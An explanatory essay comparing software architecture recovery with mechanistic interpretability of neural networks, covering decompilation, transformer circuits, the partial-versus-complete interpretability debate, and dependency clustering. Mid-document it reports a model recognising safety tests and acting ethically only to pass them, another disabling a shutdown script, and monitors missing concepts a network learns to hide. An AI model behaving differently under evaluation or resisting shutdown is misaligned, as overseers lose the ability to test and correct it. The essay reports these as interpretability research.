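# What software architecture recovery teaches about recovering algorithms from neural networks

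## Reading designs out of old code and algorithms out of trained networks

Architecture recovery means reconstructing a program's high-level design from its code and related files. Software engineers have done this for decades, mostly because they had to change old programs whose designs nobody had written down or kept up to date. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network learns its abilities from data, so nobody writes its algorithm, and researchers have to reconstruct it from the trained network.

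Software reverse engineers and interpretability researchers both start with a system that works and no reliable account of how it works. Interpretability researchers have long compared themselves with reverse engineers. How much of the engineers' experience they can use depends on what each group is looking at.

### Source code and software architecture

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language, and divide it into files. When one piece of code uses another, the link between them is called a dependency. Dependencies routinely cross files. In an online shop, for example, code in the checkout file might call a sales tax function in another file.

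Software architecture is a program's high-level design, meaning its main components, how they connect and the major decisions behind them. The shop might have one component that draws web pages and another that stores orders, and its designers might have decided that the first should never access the stored orders directly. Ordinary code has no place to record such a decision, so someone reading the files can see that there is no direct access but can't tell whether that was deliberate. As Ducasse and Pollet note in their survey *Software Architecture Reconstruction*, classes and packages, the units into which programmers group code, appear explicitly in the source, but the architecture does not.

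Some design decisions leave no trace in the code. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (Link, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2019) uses a common definition of architecture, the set of principal design decisions about a system, and explains why no method can recover that set. Designers may have made decisions that nobody implemented, the code may contain choices that nobody made on purpose, and some decisions show only when people use the system in a particular way. *View based software architecture reconstruction* (Riva, 2004) distinguishes the intended architecture, which exists in the developers' minds, from the as-implemented architecture hidden in the code.

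### Why the documentation is not enough

Design documents would settle much of this if they stayed accurate. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 practitioners at 21 organisations for *Software Architecture in Practice*. Most had seen design documents and code diverge as the software changed. They said that developers forget to update the documents under deadline pressure, fast-moving teams skip them for new features, and people leave. Some organisations refused to merge new code until its author had updated the design document, but automated checks of code against design were rare, partly because the documents were too outdated to use.

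Architecture erosion is the growing gap between a system's intended design and the system as built. Practitioners in *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) say that departing developers take knowledge with them, and that their replacements then break design rules they never learned. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021), a literature review, lists missing documentation and poor understanding of the intended architecture among the causes, and adds that bug fixes that look harmless can affect the whole design.

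*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) reports an automated search of 918 popular open-source projects for documents that refer to outdated pieces of code. The search found at least one such document in 28.9% of the projects, and the references had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. The share was only 5.4% in 1,879 Google projects, so documentation doesn't have to go out of date this often. The search probably understates how often design documents are wrong, because a document can misdescribe the design even if every name in it still exists in the code.

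AI coding agents have not obviously helped. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 code changes that agents submitted between December 2024 and August 2025, and found that 63.2% altered code without touching any documentation file. That figure is hard to interpret because the study has no human baseline, ignores comments inside the code, and counts internal cleanup that needed no new documentation. More tellingly, when an agent changed a file without documenting the change, a later change to that file included documentation within 90 days only 24% of the time, compared with 48% for files whose change was documented. The agents studied are now old, but the pattern matches what Wan and colleagues' interviewees complained about.

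### Architecture recovery and decompilation

An engineer recovering an architecture therefore treats the code as the most reliable evidence and everything else as useful but less reliable. Riva's list of evidence includes source code, records of the program running, existing design documents, knowledge of the business the program serves, and interviews with people who know the system. *Achievements and Challenges in Software Reverse Engineering*, a review of the field, sorts the analysis of this evidence by method. Static analysis reads the code without running it, dynamic analysis records what happens during a run, and historical analysis looks at who changed which files and when. The Taxonomy Project's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* uses the name "design recovery" for work that adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to observations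 of the system. Many automated methods produce a set of clusters, each a group of source files that an algorithm proposes as one component.

Decompilation differs from architecture recovery, although both are called "reverse engineering". A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs, and discards most of what made the source readable. A decompiler tries to reconstruct something like the source from the binary.

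*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) compares two decompiled versions of a small function. The original, `createDimensions`, takes a number called `size` and finds two whole numbers whose product is `size`. Ghidra, a widely used decompiler, produces code that behaves correctly but names the function `FUN_00101140` and its inputs `param_1` and `param_2`. LLM4Decompile, a decompiler built on a language model, produces code that is much easier to read but wrong, because it omits the check that the two numbers multiply to `size`. The remedy in *Decaf* is to generate many candidates, recompile them, and use a second model to pick the one whose machine code looks most like the original. On one benchmark, 83.9% of the chosen functions passed their tests, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier neural decompiler.

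Even a perfect decompilation yields only source code, which is roughly where architecture recovery starts. A reader who has the source of `createDimensions` knows how the function finds its two factors, but not which component it belongs to or why the program needs it. An engineer with only a binary would have to decompile it before recovering the architecture.

### What is inside a trained network

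A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the internal values that it computes afresh for each input. Before training begins, the developers choose the network layout: how many layers of calculation there are, how large they are and how they connect. (Machine-learning researchers usually say "architecture" for this, a word with quite another meaning in software engineering.)

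Most language models are transformers. *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, explains them in programmers' terms, using the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its author, Nelson Elhage, is a software engineer who joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, GPT-3 keeps a running list of 12,288 numbers, called the residual stream. The list passes through 96 layers, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. The 12,288 numbers for "bank" after the tenth layer are examples of activations, and they can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about money. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

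Each layer of GPT-3 has two kinds of unit, attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, and each layer has 96 of them. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the list at a single position, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed list of numbers, which it adds back to the list at that position. Each neuron's computation is almost trivial on its own, but each layer has 49,152 neurons, and the whole model has about 4.7 million.

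In a small enough network, a researcher can read the algorithm straight off the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, begin with a transformer that has no layers at all. One table of weights, $W_E$, turns a token into a list of numbers, and another, $W_U$, turns the list into scores for the next token. The whole network is then

$$T = W_U W_E$$

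Multiplying the two tables gives one large table with a score for every pair of tokens. Since the network receives only the current token, the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow each one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A network with two layers of attention heads can learn something closer to an algorithm. Given the sequence "ABABA", such a network can predict "B". A head in the first layer marks each token with the one that came before it. A head in the second layer, which Elhage and colleagues named an induction head, finds an earlier position whose mark matches the current "A" and copies the token at that position. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behaviour.

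A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers take to represent something. The standard examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which some neurons respond to curves and others to cars. Chris Olah writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give. If any function of the input counts as a feature, so does a detector for "car and cat", which seems like an arbitrary mixture.

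### The comparison with compiled programs

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of articles that began in March 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the term was meant to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer but don't explain its internal steps. They credit Elhage and colleagues with first explicitly defining it, in December 2021, as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

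Researchers still use this wording, but they disagree about how much an explanation must cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some now demand a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of an explanation, because they don't show how the network recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still gives reverse engineering as the field's aim, and calls for explanations of small parts that eventually add up to an understanding of the whole network. Engineers want something similar from a software architecture.

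Olah worked the comparison out in June 2022, in the essay on interpretable bases, with a table of correspondences:

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network layout |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

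The argument behind the table starts with the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can understand a large network by trying them all. The same is true of ordinary programs, but programmers can understand those by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but nobody knows how to read them.

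The statement `y = x + 5` means little until the reader knows what `x` and `y` stand for, so a reverse engineer working on a binary first has to divide the computer's memory into variables. Olah argues that a network researcher likewise has to divide the activations into pieces that can be understood separately. Single neurons would be convenient pieces, and they sometimes work, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

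Olah ranks this task above finding a network's modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but the essay calls a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying". Architecture recovery is about finding modules, and an engineer grouping source files already knows where each file begins and ends and what most of the variables are. If Olah is right, much of the engineers' experience concerns a step that comes second when studying a network.

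The left column of the table also includes a binary, but architecture recovery usually begins with readable source code, complete with names and folders, and sometimes the original authors can still answer questions. The network researcher is worse off than even someone with only a binary. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's write-up of a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Yona rarely tries to decompile a whole program, and usually guesses how a programmer would have written the part in question, then looks for evidence that narrows the guess. For example, heavy floating-point multiplication in code that receives images probably means decompression. This works because programs represent images in a few standard ways and because a person wrote the code. Nanda notes that finding the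 representations in a network takes a great deal of effort, and there is no programmer whose habits one could guess.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shows how much it matters whether a network has an author. In this experiment, AI models wrote a network's weights directly, with no training. OpenAI's Astra wrote a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 then each translated those weights back into Python without knowing what the game was, and their programs matched the network in every board situation. But this network had been designed, and its weights were very different from those of a trained one. Astra had set only 4% of them, with a typical size of 10 and some as large as 1,000, so the network's decision units switched fully on or off. A network that learned the game by ordinary training used nearly all of its weights, at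 a typical size of 0.08.

Algorithms can sometimes be recovered from trained networks too. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that rewrites small transformers in a variant of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute, and then simplifies the program while trying to preserve the network's behaviour. The method relies on an assumption that tends to hold for networks that still work on inputs longer than those in their training, and theory had already predicted that such networks would have short programs. This does not establish whether large language models contain similarly simple programs.

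### What each investigator has to work with

The researcher also has advantages that the comparison with binaries leaves out. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) observes that the usual interpretability methods run the network, examine its internal states, or both. Reading only the weights is the exception, and it is the method most similar to reading a program.

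| Evidence | Engineer with source code | Reverse engineer with a binary | Researcher with a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Files, folders, functions, variables | Mostly gone | None for anything the network learned |
| Written explanation | Comments and design documents, often stale | Perhaps a user manual | None of the learned algorithm, though papers may cover layout and training |
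| Ready-made grouping | Folders and packages | Little | Layers, heads and neurons, all fixed before training |
| Authors | Sometimes available for interview | Usually out of reach, but human | Nobody wrote the algorithm |
| Stated purpose | Requirements | A guess from what the program does | A training objective, such as predicting the next token |
| Running the system | Needs a version that compiles | Usually possible | Any input, as often as the researcher likes |
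| Internal values | Visible with extra tools | Visible in a debugger | Every value open to reading and overwriting |

In the last two rows, the network researcher has the advantage, though only by degree. Engineers can also run and alter programs, but an altered program may crash. A network nearly always returns some output after a researcher overwrites one of its activations, so it is practical to run thousands of such experiments automatically. Saphra and Wiegreffe count this freedom to intervene as a great advantage over the study of brains. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that researchers can record every weight and activation, even during training, and conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. All this requires having the weights, and an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model has little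 beyond its inputs and outputs.

The case for learning from software engineers therefore rests on an analogy that needs testing at each step of the work. Lessons that engineers learned by reading file names or questioning authors have no obvious counterpart in a network. What they learned about checking a proposed design against a running system might carry over well, and network researchers can run far more checks.

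## Deciding what to recover and how much of it

An engineer recovering an architecture has to decide what question it should answer. Suppose the designers of the online shop ruled that the component that draws web pages must never read the stored orders directly, but years later a programmer wrote a "recent purchases" page that does. The rule is part of the intended design, but the design as built includes the page that breaks it. An engineer adding a second currency may need neither design, only a list of the places where the program handles prices.

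The engineer needs to read only a fraction of the code for the currency task. Recovering the design as built requires reading all of the code, and perhaps records of the program running. To recover the intended design, the engineer also needs to consult documents or ask people, because the engineer can't tell from the code whether anyone approved the new page as an exception.

### Decisions that left no trace

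Two shops could have identical code even if only one of them had the rule about stored orders, so no algorithm can recover that rule from the code alone. Link and colleagues therefore prefer a less demanding definition of architecture, taken from an international standard, which covers a system's fundamental properties as "embodied in its elements, relationships, and in the principles of its design". Code can embody a property without recording whether anyone chose it, so an automated method has some hope of recovering architecture in this sense.

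Other records sometimes preserve design decisions. *Relationships between Software Architecture and Source Code in Practice* (Tian, Liang and Babar, 2021) mentions a tool called RecoAr that looks for them in a project's version history and issue tracker, where developers discuss bugs and planned changes. It can find only what developers wrote down. Few of the 87 practitioners who answered the paper's survey used specialised tools to relate architecture to code, and they named cost and effort as the main obstacles. The survey went to about 1,000 people, so the sample may not be typical, but the complaint is plausible because recovering more than a task needs takes a lot of work.

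A trained network has no intended design in this sense, because nobody wrote its algorithm. Researchers can recover all or part of the algorithm as built, and most of their disagreement is about how much to aim for.

### Whether a recovered design is any use

Link and colleagues argue that it is fairly easy to show that a recovered architecture is accurate, but harder to show that it is useful. They tested three automated methods on the phone operating system Android and on two data-processing systems, Apache Hadoop and Apache Chukwa. PKG reports the packages that programmers have already sorted the code into. ACDC groups files whose dependencies form certain common patterns. ARC identifies "topics", which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and groups files by their topics and dependencies.

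The study bases its criteria on how maintainers work in small steps, in teams, and on different parts of a system at once. It lists accuracy as an eighth criterion but does not measure it.

| Criterion | PKG | ACDC (clustering) | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a structure and the reasons for it | No reasons | Only if the cluster names are informative | Only if the topics make sense |
| Finishes on systems of any size | Yes | Crashed on Android | Ran out of memory on Android |
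| Explains why a file is in its cluster | Yes, by its package | No | Gives only a topic number |
| Small edits cause small changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same input gives the same result | Yes | Yes | No |
| A half-finished change looks half finished | Yes | Probably, for small changes | No |
| A change in one part leaves unrelated parts alone | Yes | Not always predictable | No |

ARC is the most serious attempt to explain what each part of a system is for, but it performed worst. When Link and colleagues changed one letter in a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does, the new clusters were only 61.4% similar to the old ones by the MojoFM measure. Some of that difference may not have come from the edit, because repeated runs on an unchanged version of Chukwa were less than 72% similar on average. ARC's topics were also poor. One of Chukwa's topics consisted largely of words from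 the software licence at the top of its files, and 67 of Hadoop's 100 topics included the word "hadoop".

No maintainers took part in the study, so it tests only conditions for usefulness. But some of these failures would make the result useless to almost any maintainer. Someone who moves two files and reruns ARC can't tell the effect of the move from noise. PKG avoids this problem, but its output is little more than a folder listing. An earlier comparison made such methods look better by trying several settings and keeping the result closest to an expert's answer. A maintainer who needs architecture recovery doesn't have an expert's answer to tune against.

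### How reverse engineers avoid reading everything

People who reverse engineer binaries start with less information than a maintainer has, and they usually choose to recover very little of the program. Itay Yona told Nanda in 2022 that trying to reverse engineer a whole program rigorously is "a massive waste of time".

Yona's example is finding the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong serial number produces a pop-up window, and the program has to call a standard Windows function, `MessageBoxA`, to display it. The reverse engineer sets a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place that creates a pop-up, then enters a wrong number and sees which breakpoint triggers. The engineer can then follow the call stack, a list of the functions in progress at that moment, back to the check while reading very little of Photoshop's code.

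Nanda had assumed the goal was to turn the whole binary back into source code, and was surprised by how much Yona emphasized choosing what to ignore. Other reverse engineers describe their work similarly. Margin Research's *An opinionated guide on how to reverse engineer software, part 1* (2021), written by someone with 12 years in the profession, advises readers to do only as much as their final goal requires. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 reverse engineers retrace a recent job on a shared screen. The engineers typically got an overview of the program, picked out the functions most likely to matter, and tested guesses about those by running the program or reading closely. Votipka and colleagues caution that a study of this kind can't establish how common or effective a practice is.

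Yona also said that novices get lost in details while experts work from the top down. Measurements partly support this. *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 novices with 33 experts and found that novices spent four times as long on useless code. But novices also took much longer over useful code, so the share of total time spent on useless code was almost equal in the two groups, at 8.6% and 8.3%. Experts did read more selectively, often recognising irrelevant branches quickly and skipping them, while novices spent more time working through them.

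Readers of Nanda's notes raised two objections. One was that experts can skip details only because they once learned them thoroughly, so beginners who skip them too will learn the wrong lesson. Nanda partly concedes this in the notes. Yona treats a solid grasp of how processors work as a prerequisite, and Nanda thought that interpretability researchers were still mostly building their intuitions by studying small systems closely.

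The other objection came from Magin, who was working on automated reverse engineering at a research institute. Magin argued that human experts can read selectively only because of decades of work on tools. Programs such as IDA and Ghidra first analyse the whole binary, which can take hours for a large file, and present it in a form that people can search. On this account, network researchers would need equivalent tools before they could use the same selective approach.

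### The case for working on part of a network

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", tests on current models that should track progress towards some safety goal.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fixed a broken safety test with very little understanding of the network. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted this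 vector while the model ran, they partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind also gives reasons to think that complete reverse engineering is out of reach. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the features hard to separate. When researchers ablate one part, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show cleanly what the ablated part did. Models that use tools and hold long conversations add complexity that no single run of the network contains. The team suspects that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics, and that nearly all of the field's successes concern the legible structure. (Whether some networks have any short description at all is a separate problem.)

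The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the closest parallel to Link and colleagues' distinction between accuracy and usefulness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. The team spent much of 2024 improving these autoencoders, and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reproduced the activations. Nobody knew how much a given error mattered in practice. When researchers tried the features on actual tasks, they found them good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but often worse than simpler methods when they already knew what they were looking for. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, too, the simpler method, a vector from one pair of prompts, did better.

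Some questions can be answered without examining the network's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

### The case for understanding all of it

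Full understanding still has prominent defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has described the aim as an MRI precise enough to "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The most direct reply to the Google DeepMind team came the same month from Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares partial methods with debugging a program by inserting print statements. Each experiment yields a little information, which a programmer can piece together into a misleading picture. Switching to a real debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

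Gao also argues that advanced AI may look very different from current models, and that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who repairs software by toggling settings until it runs again takes the same risk. Other supporters of full understanding added that partial methods are limited, because once developers use a warning sign inside a network to correct its behaviour, they create pressure for the sign to become hidden.

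Gao disagrees with the Google DeepMind team's complaint that ambitious work lacks good feedback, and points to circuits as an area of measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they did this in networks they had trained from scratch to have few connections, which is closer to writing clean software than to recovering the design of old software. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* acknowledges "a long path" from such circuits to the company's most powerful models. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. Gao takes this to mean there is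 plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could as easily see it as support for Google DeepMind's position.

Later work sharpened the arguments on both sides. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and task performance together, because methods that examine a network's internals have to compete on the task with simpler methods that don't, and only work that wins continues. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the research organisation ARC, tests how far away full understanding is, using a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

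ARC gives "fully understands" a definite meaning. It asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. It then counts, in bits, the surprising facts that had to be looked up for the deduction, plus any surprise left in the result. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which closely matched the measured rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions took 4, and confirming two near-exact equalities took 22. They judged the total of 40 bits plausible for a network this accurate.

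Such networks were still a challenge in August 2026, when *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposed a more modest target. The target is to deduce an estimate at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing.

### What a partial account cannot rule out

Subtracting the vector from Sonnet 4.5 depended on a claim about one direction and one behaviour, which the researchers could test by making the change. Their conclusion about the model is less secure. Google DeepMind's team points out that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness, in which case the edit itself could have produced some of the 8%, though the team doubts that it did. Still, a partial account supports the edit better than it supports a claim about how the model would have behaved outside a test.

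A claim that a network contains no harmful mechanism is much broader, because it covers every part of the network and every possible input. One counterexample would refute it, however many harmless circuits researchers had found. If they had explained 99% of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons, about 47,000 would remain unexplained. ARC's unsolved network has only 16 neurons, and ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of them compute. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that performs the task better. They still could not deduce how often the original network gets the answer right, because most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected and the small errors in ARC's approximations add up.

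Supporters of partial work can answer that nobody needs certainty. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. How much that helps depends on whether the same concepts are missed every time. Suppose a monitor can recognise 90% of a network's concepts and detects each of those 90% of the times it occurs. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a recognisable concept three times in a row is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. But the monitor will never detect the other 10% of concepts, however long it runs. If training has pushed the network to hide something, it is likely to be among them. The other techniques therefore have to detect what the monitor misses, and researchers need evidence that they do.

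The demand for completeness also counts against the ambitious side. An early reply to Gao pointed out that even a perfect answer to one specific question requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. It concluded that full human understanding is probably unattainable, since a large network contains more detail than a person can hold. Similarly, in the 2022 discussion of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to "cars and elephants")*, one participant said the main obstacle was people's ability to comprehend a full explanation. The argument for completeness therefore establishes what a guarantee would require, but not whether anyone can provide one.

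Software engineers can sometimes prove that something is absent from a program without understanding much of it. To check that no web page reads the shop's orders directly, an engineer can list every dependency that leads out of the web-page component and see whether any reaches the order store. The list has to be complete, but the engineer doesn't need to know how either component works. This works because most pieces of a program have no connection to each other. In a transformer, every head and neuron adds its result to the same residual stream, which all later layers read, so researchers can seldom rule out an influence by pointing to a missing connection. The Photoshop trick has the same problem, since a harmful mechanism doesn't have to call anything like `MessageBoxA`.

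ARC hopes to get complete coverage with algorithms that deduce properties of a whole network and don't need a person to understand the explanation. It describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

| Purpose | What the investigator has to recover | Completeness required |
|---|---|---|
| Fix or extend one part of a program | The code involved and whatever depends on it | Partial |
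| Find one function in a binary | A trail from visible behaviour to the function | Partial, often a tiny fraction |
| Check one design rule in a program | Every dependency that could break the rule | All relevant dependencies, but little understanding of the code |
| Change one behaviour of a network | A direction or circuit that controls it, with tests for side effects | Partial |
| Watch a network for a known concept | A reliable sign of that concept | Partial, if the network has not learned to hide the sign |
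| Show that a network contains no harmful mechanism | Everything that could affect its output on any input | The whole network |

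## Extracting dependencies and grouping them into parts

To recover a program's whole design as built, an engineer usually starts by listing its dependencies. An algorithm then groups the files into clusters, mostly by looking for files with many dependencies on one another. *Case study on which relations to use for clustering-based software architecture recovery* (Stavropoulou, Grigoriou and Kontogiannis, 2017) points out that researchers have put most of their effort into the grouping and much less into which dependencies to include.

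### Include and symbol dependencies

Suppose the online shop's programmers use the language C. The file `checkout.c` calls a function, `sales_tax`, whose code is in `tax.c`. C programmers usually declare such a function in a separate header file, `tax.h`, and put a line at the top of `checkout.c` that includes the header. A tool that collects these lines records a link from `checkout.c` to `tax.h`, which is an include dependency. It misses the link to `tax.c`, where the calculation happens. A tool that looks up which file defines `sales_tax` finds that link, which is a symbol dependency. (Symbols are the names of functions and variables.)

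Include lines also produce false links. If someone removes the call to `sales_tax` but leaves the include line, the tool still links `checkout.c` to `tax.h`. If `tax.h` includes `currency.h`, the tool links `checkout.c` to `currency.h` as well, whether or not the checkout code uses it.

*Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques* (Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues, 2017) measured both errors. In the web browser Chromium, which has about 10 million lines of code, the researchers found 1,183,799 include dependencies but only 297,530 symbol dependencies. In the Unix shell Bash, the include lines revealed just 4 links between non-header files, which hold most of the working code, while symbol analysis found 1,035. The researchers checked a random sample of 343 symbol dependencies by hand and found no mistakes, but they did not measure how many real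 dependencies their tool missed.

They then gave both lists to the same algorithms and compared the results with designs that each project's developers had approved. One of their measures, a2a, counts the additions, removals and moves that would turn one design into the other. Symbol dependencies raised a2a scores by 9 percentage points on average. For Bash, the algorithms scored 63% to 69% with include dependencies and 79% to 84% with symbol dependencies, so the choice of list affected the scores more than the choice of algorithm.

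The case is weaker on MoJoFM, the similarity measure that Link and colleagues used. On Bash, most algorithms scored lower with symbol dependencies, and their scores ranged from 24% to 57%, so the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. Across all five programs in the study, switching to symbol dependencies made no statistically significant difference to MoJoFM. The two measures may disagree partly because a2a is sensitive to files missing from the recovered design. A better dependency list can improve a2a by covering more files, even if the grouping is no better.

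Listing more dependencies doesn't always improve the results. If `checkout.c` depends on `tax.c` and `tax.c` depends on `rounding.c`, an engineer could also list that `checkout.c` depends indirectly on `rounding.c`. For ITK, an image-processing toolkit, adding indirect dependencies increased the total from 30,784 to more than 19 million, and none of the algorithms could handle that many. On the smaller programs, adding them mostly made the results worse or left them unchanged.

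Stavropoulou and colleagues tested how many kinds of relation between pieces of code an engineer needs to extract. They ran a clustering algorithm on all 8,192 combinations of 13 kinds, such as one function calling another. A small set that a simple text search can extract gave designs close to the one from all 13. Because the designs were judged against the one from the full set, this is better evidence that many relations are redundant than that the designs are right.

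### Calls that the program resolves while running

Even a careful symbol analysis can't always determine which code a call will reach. Suppose the shop's checkout code calls `payment.charge()`, and the program has different versions of `charge` for cards, gift cards and bank transfers. How the customer pays determines which version runs, so the line of code alone doesn't identify the file it depends on.

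Lutellier and colleagues compared three ways to handle such calls: ignoring them, linking them only to the general `Payment` class named in the code, or linking them to every specialised version. Ignoring them loses real dependencies, and it lowered a2a scores by 11 points on average compared with linking to every version. Linking to every version adds dependencies that may never matter. If the shop has 20 payment methods, one line of code produces 20 dependencies, including some on methods the shop has never switched on.

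The best choice depended on the program. Calls of this kind made up more than 75% of ITK's dependencies, and every algorithm did better on a2a when the list included all the versions. For two smaller Java programs, the algorithms usually did better when it included only the general class. C programs can also call a function through a variable that stores its location, but the researchers' tool didn't handle those calls.

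### How three algorithms group files

*ACDC* (Tzerpos and Holt, 2000) introduced the Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering, which looks for patterns that people use when they divide up a program by hand. The main pattern is the dominator. One file dominates another if every chain of dependencies leading to the second file passes through the first. If the rest of the shop can reach `tax.c`, `discount.c` and `shipping.c` only through `checkout.c`, then `checkout.c` dominates all three. The algorithm puts the four files in one cluster and can name it after `checkout.c`. If the checkout and the product catalogue both use `currency.c`, then `checkout.c` doesn't dominate that file, because the catalogue can reach it without going through `checkout.c`.

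The clustering algorithm ACDC works in two stages, according to a description from York University. It first builds a skeleton from the patterns it finds. It then assigns each leftover file to the cluster that depends on it most, so `currency.c` might join either the checkout or the catalogue. General utilities go into one cluster called "Support". The algorithm isn't suitable for programs with fewer than 100 source files.

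False dependencies can do a lot of damage when clustering relies on the dominator pattern. One leftover include line in the catalogue can create a path to the tax code that bypasses `checkout.c`, which removes the tax code from the checkout cluster. Lutellier and colleagues tested the clustering algorithm ACDC on ArchStudio, a program for designing software architectures. With include dependencies, 9% of the approved clusters had a more-than-half match among ACDC's clusters. With symbol dependencies, and run-time calls linked only to the general class, 56% did.

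Bunch searches for the grouping with the highest modularity score, which is high if most dependencies stay inside clusters. It uses hill climbing, which starts with some grouping, tries small changes such as moving one file, and keeps a change that raises the score. One version takes the first improvement it finds, while another examines all the small changes and takes the best. On Chromium, the quicker version needed 20 to 24 hours and the more thorough one had not finished after 24, whereas the clustering algorithm ACDC took at most two hours. Hill climbing can also stop at a grouping that no small change improves, even if a very different grouping would score higher.

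ARC, the clustering method that Link and colleagues tested on Android and Hadoop, groups files by the words in their comments and in the names of their functions and variables. A statistical model finds topics in these words and estimates how much of each file belongs to each topic. A tax file might be 70% about prices and 30% about addresses. ARC then repeatedly merges the most similar clusters until it reaches the number of clusters the user chose. The version that Lutellier and colleagues ran ignores dependencies.

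*Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how Bunch and ARC can fail on an easy case. The XML toolkit Libxml2 contains an eight-file component called trio, which formats text for printing. Of the 17 file dependencies that involve these files, 14 stay within the component, and 1,811 of the toolkit's 1,857 uses of the word "trio" are in these files. An engineer would probably find the component in minutes.

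Bunch put trio in a cluster with 31 other files. The main link to the outside was `xpath.c`, through which many components communicate. Bunch treated `xpath.c` as closely connected to trio, but when Zhang and colleagues counted dependencies between individual functions and variables, only 13 of the 1,359 that involved `xpath.c` also involved trio. ARC split trio into three clusters and put an unrelated configuration file in one of them, probably because that file contains the word "trio" 11 times.

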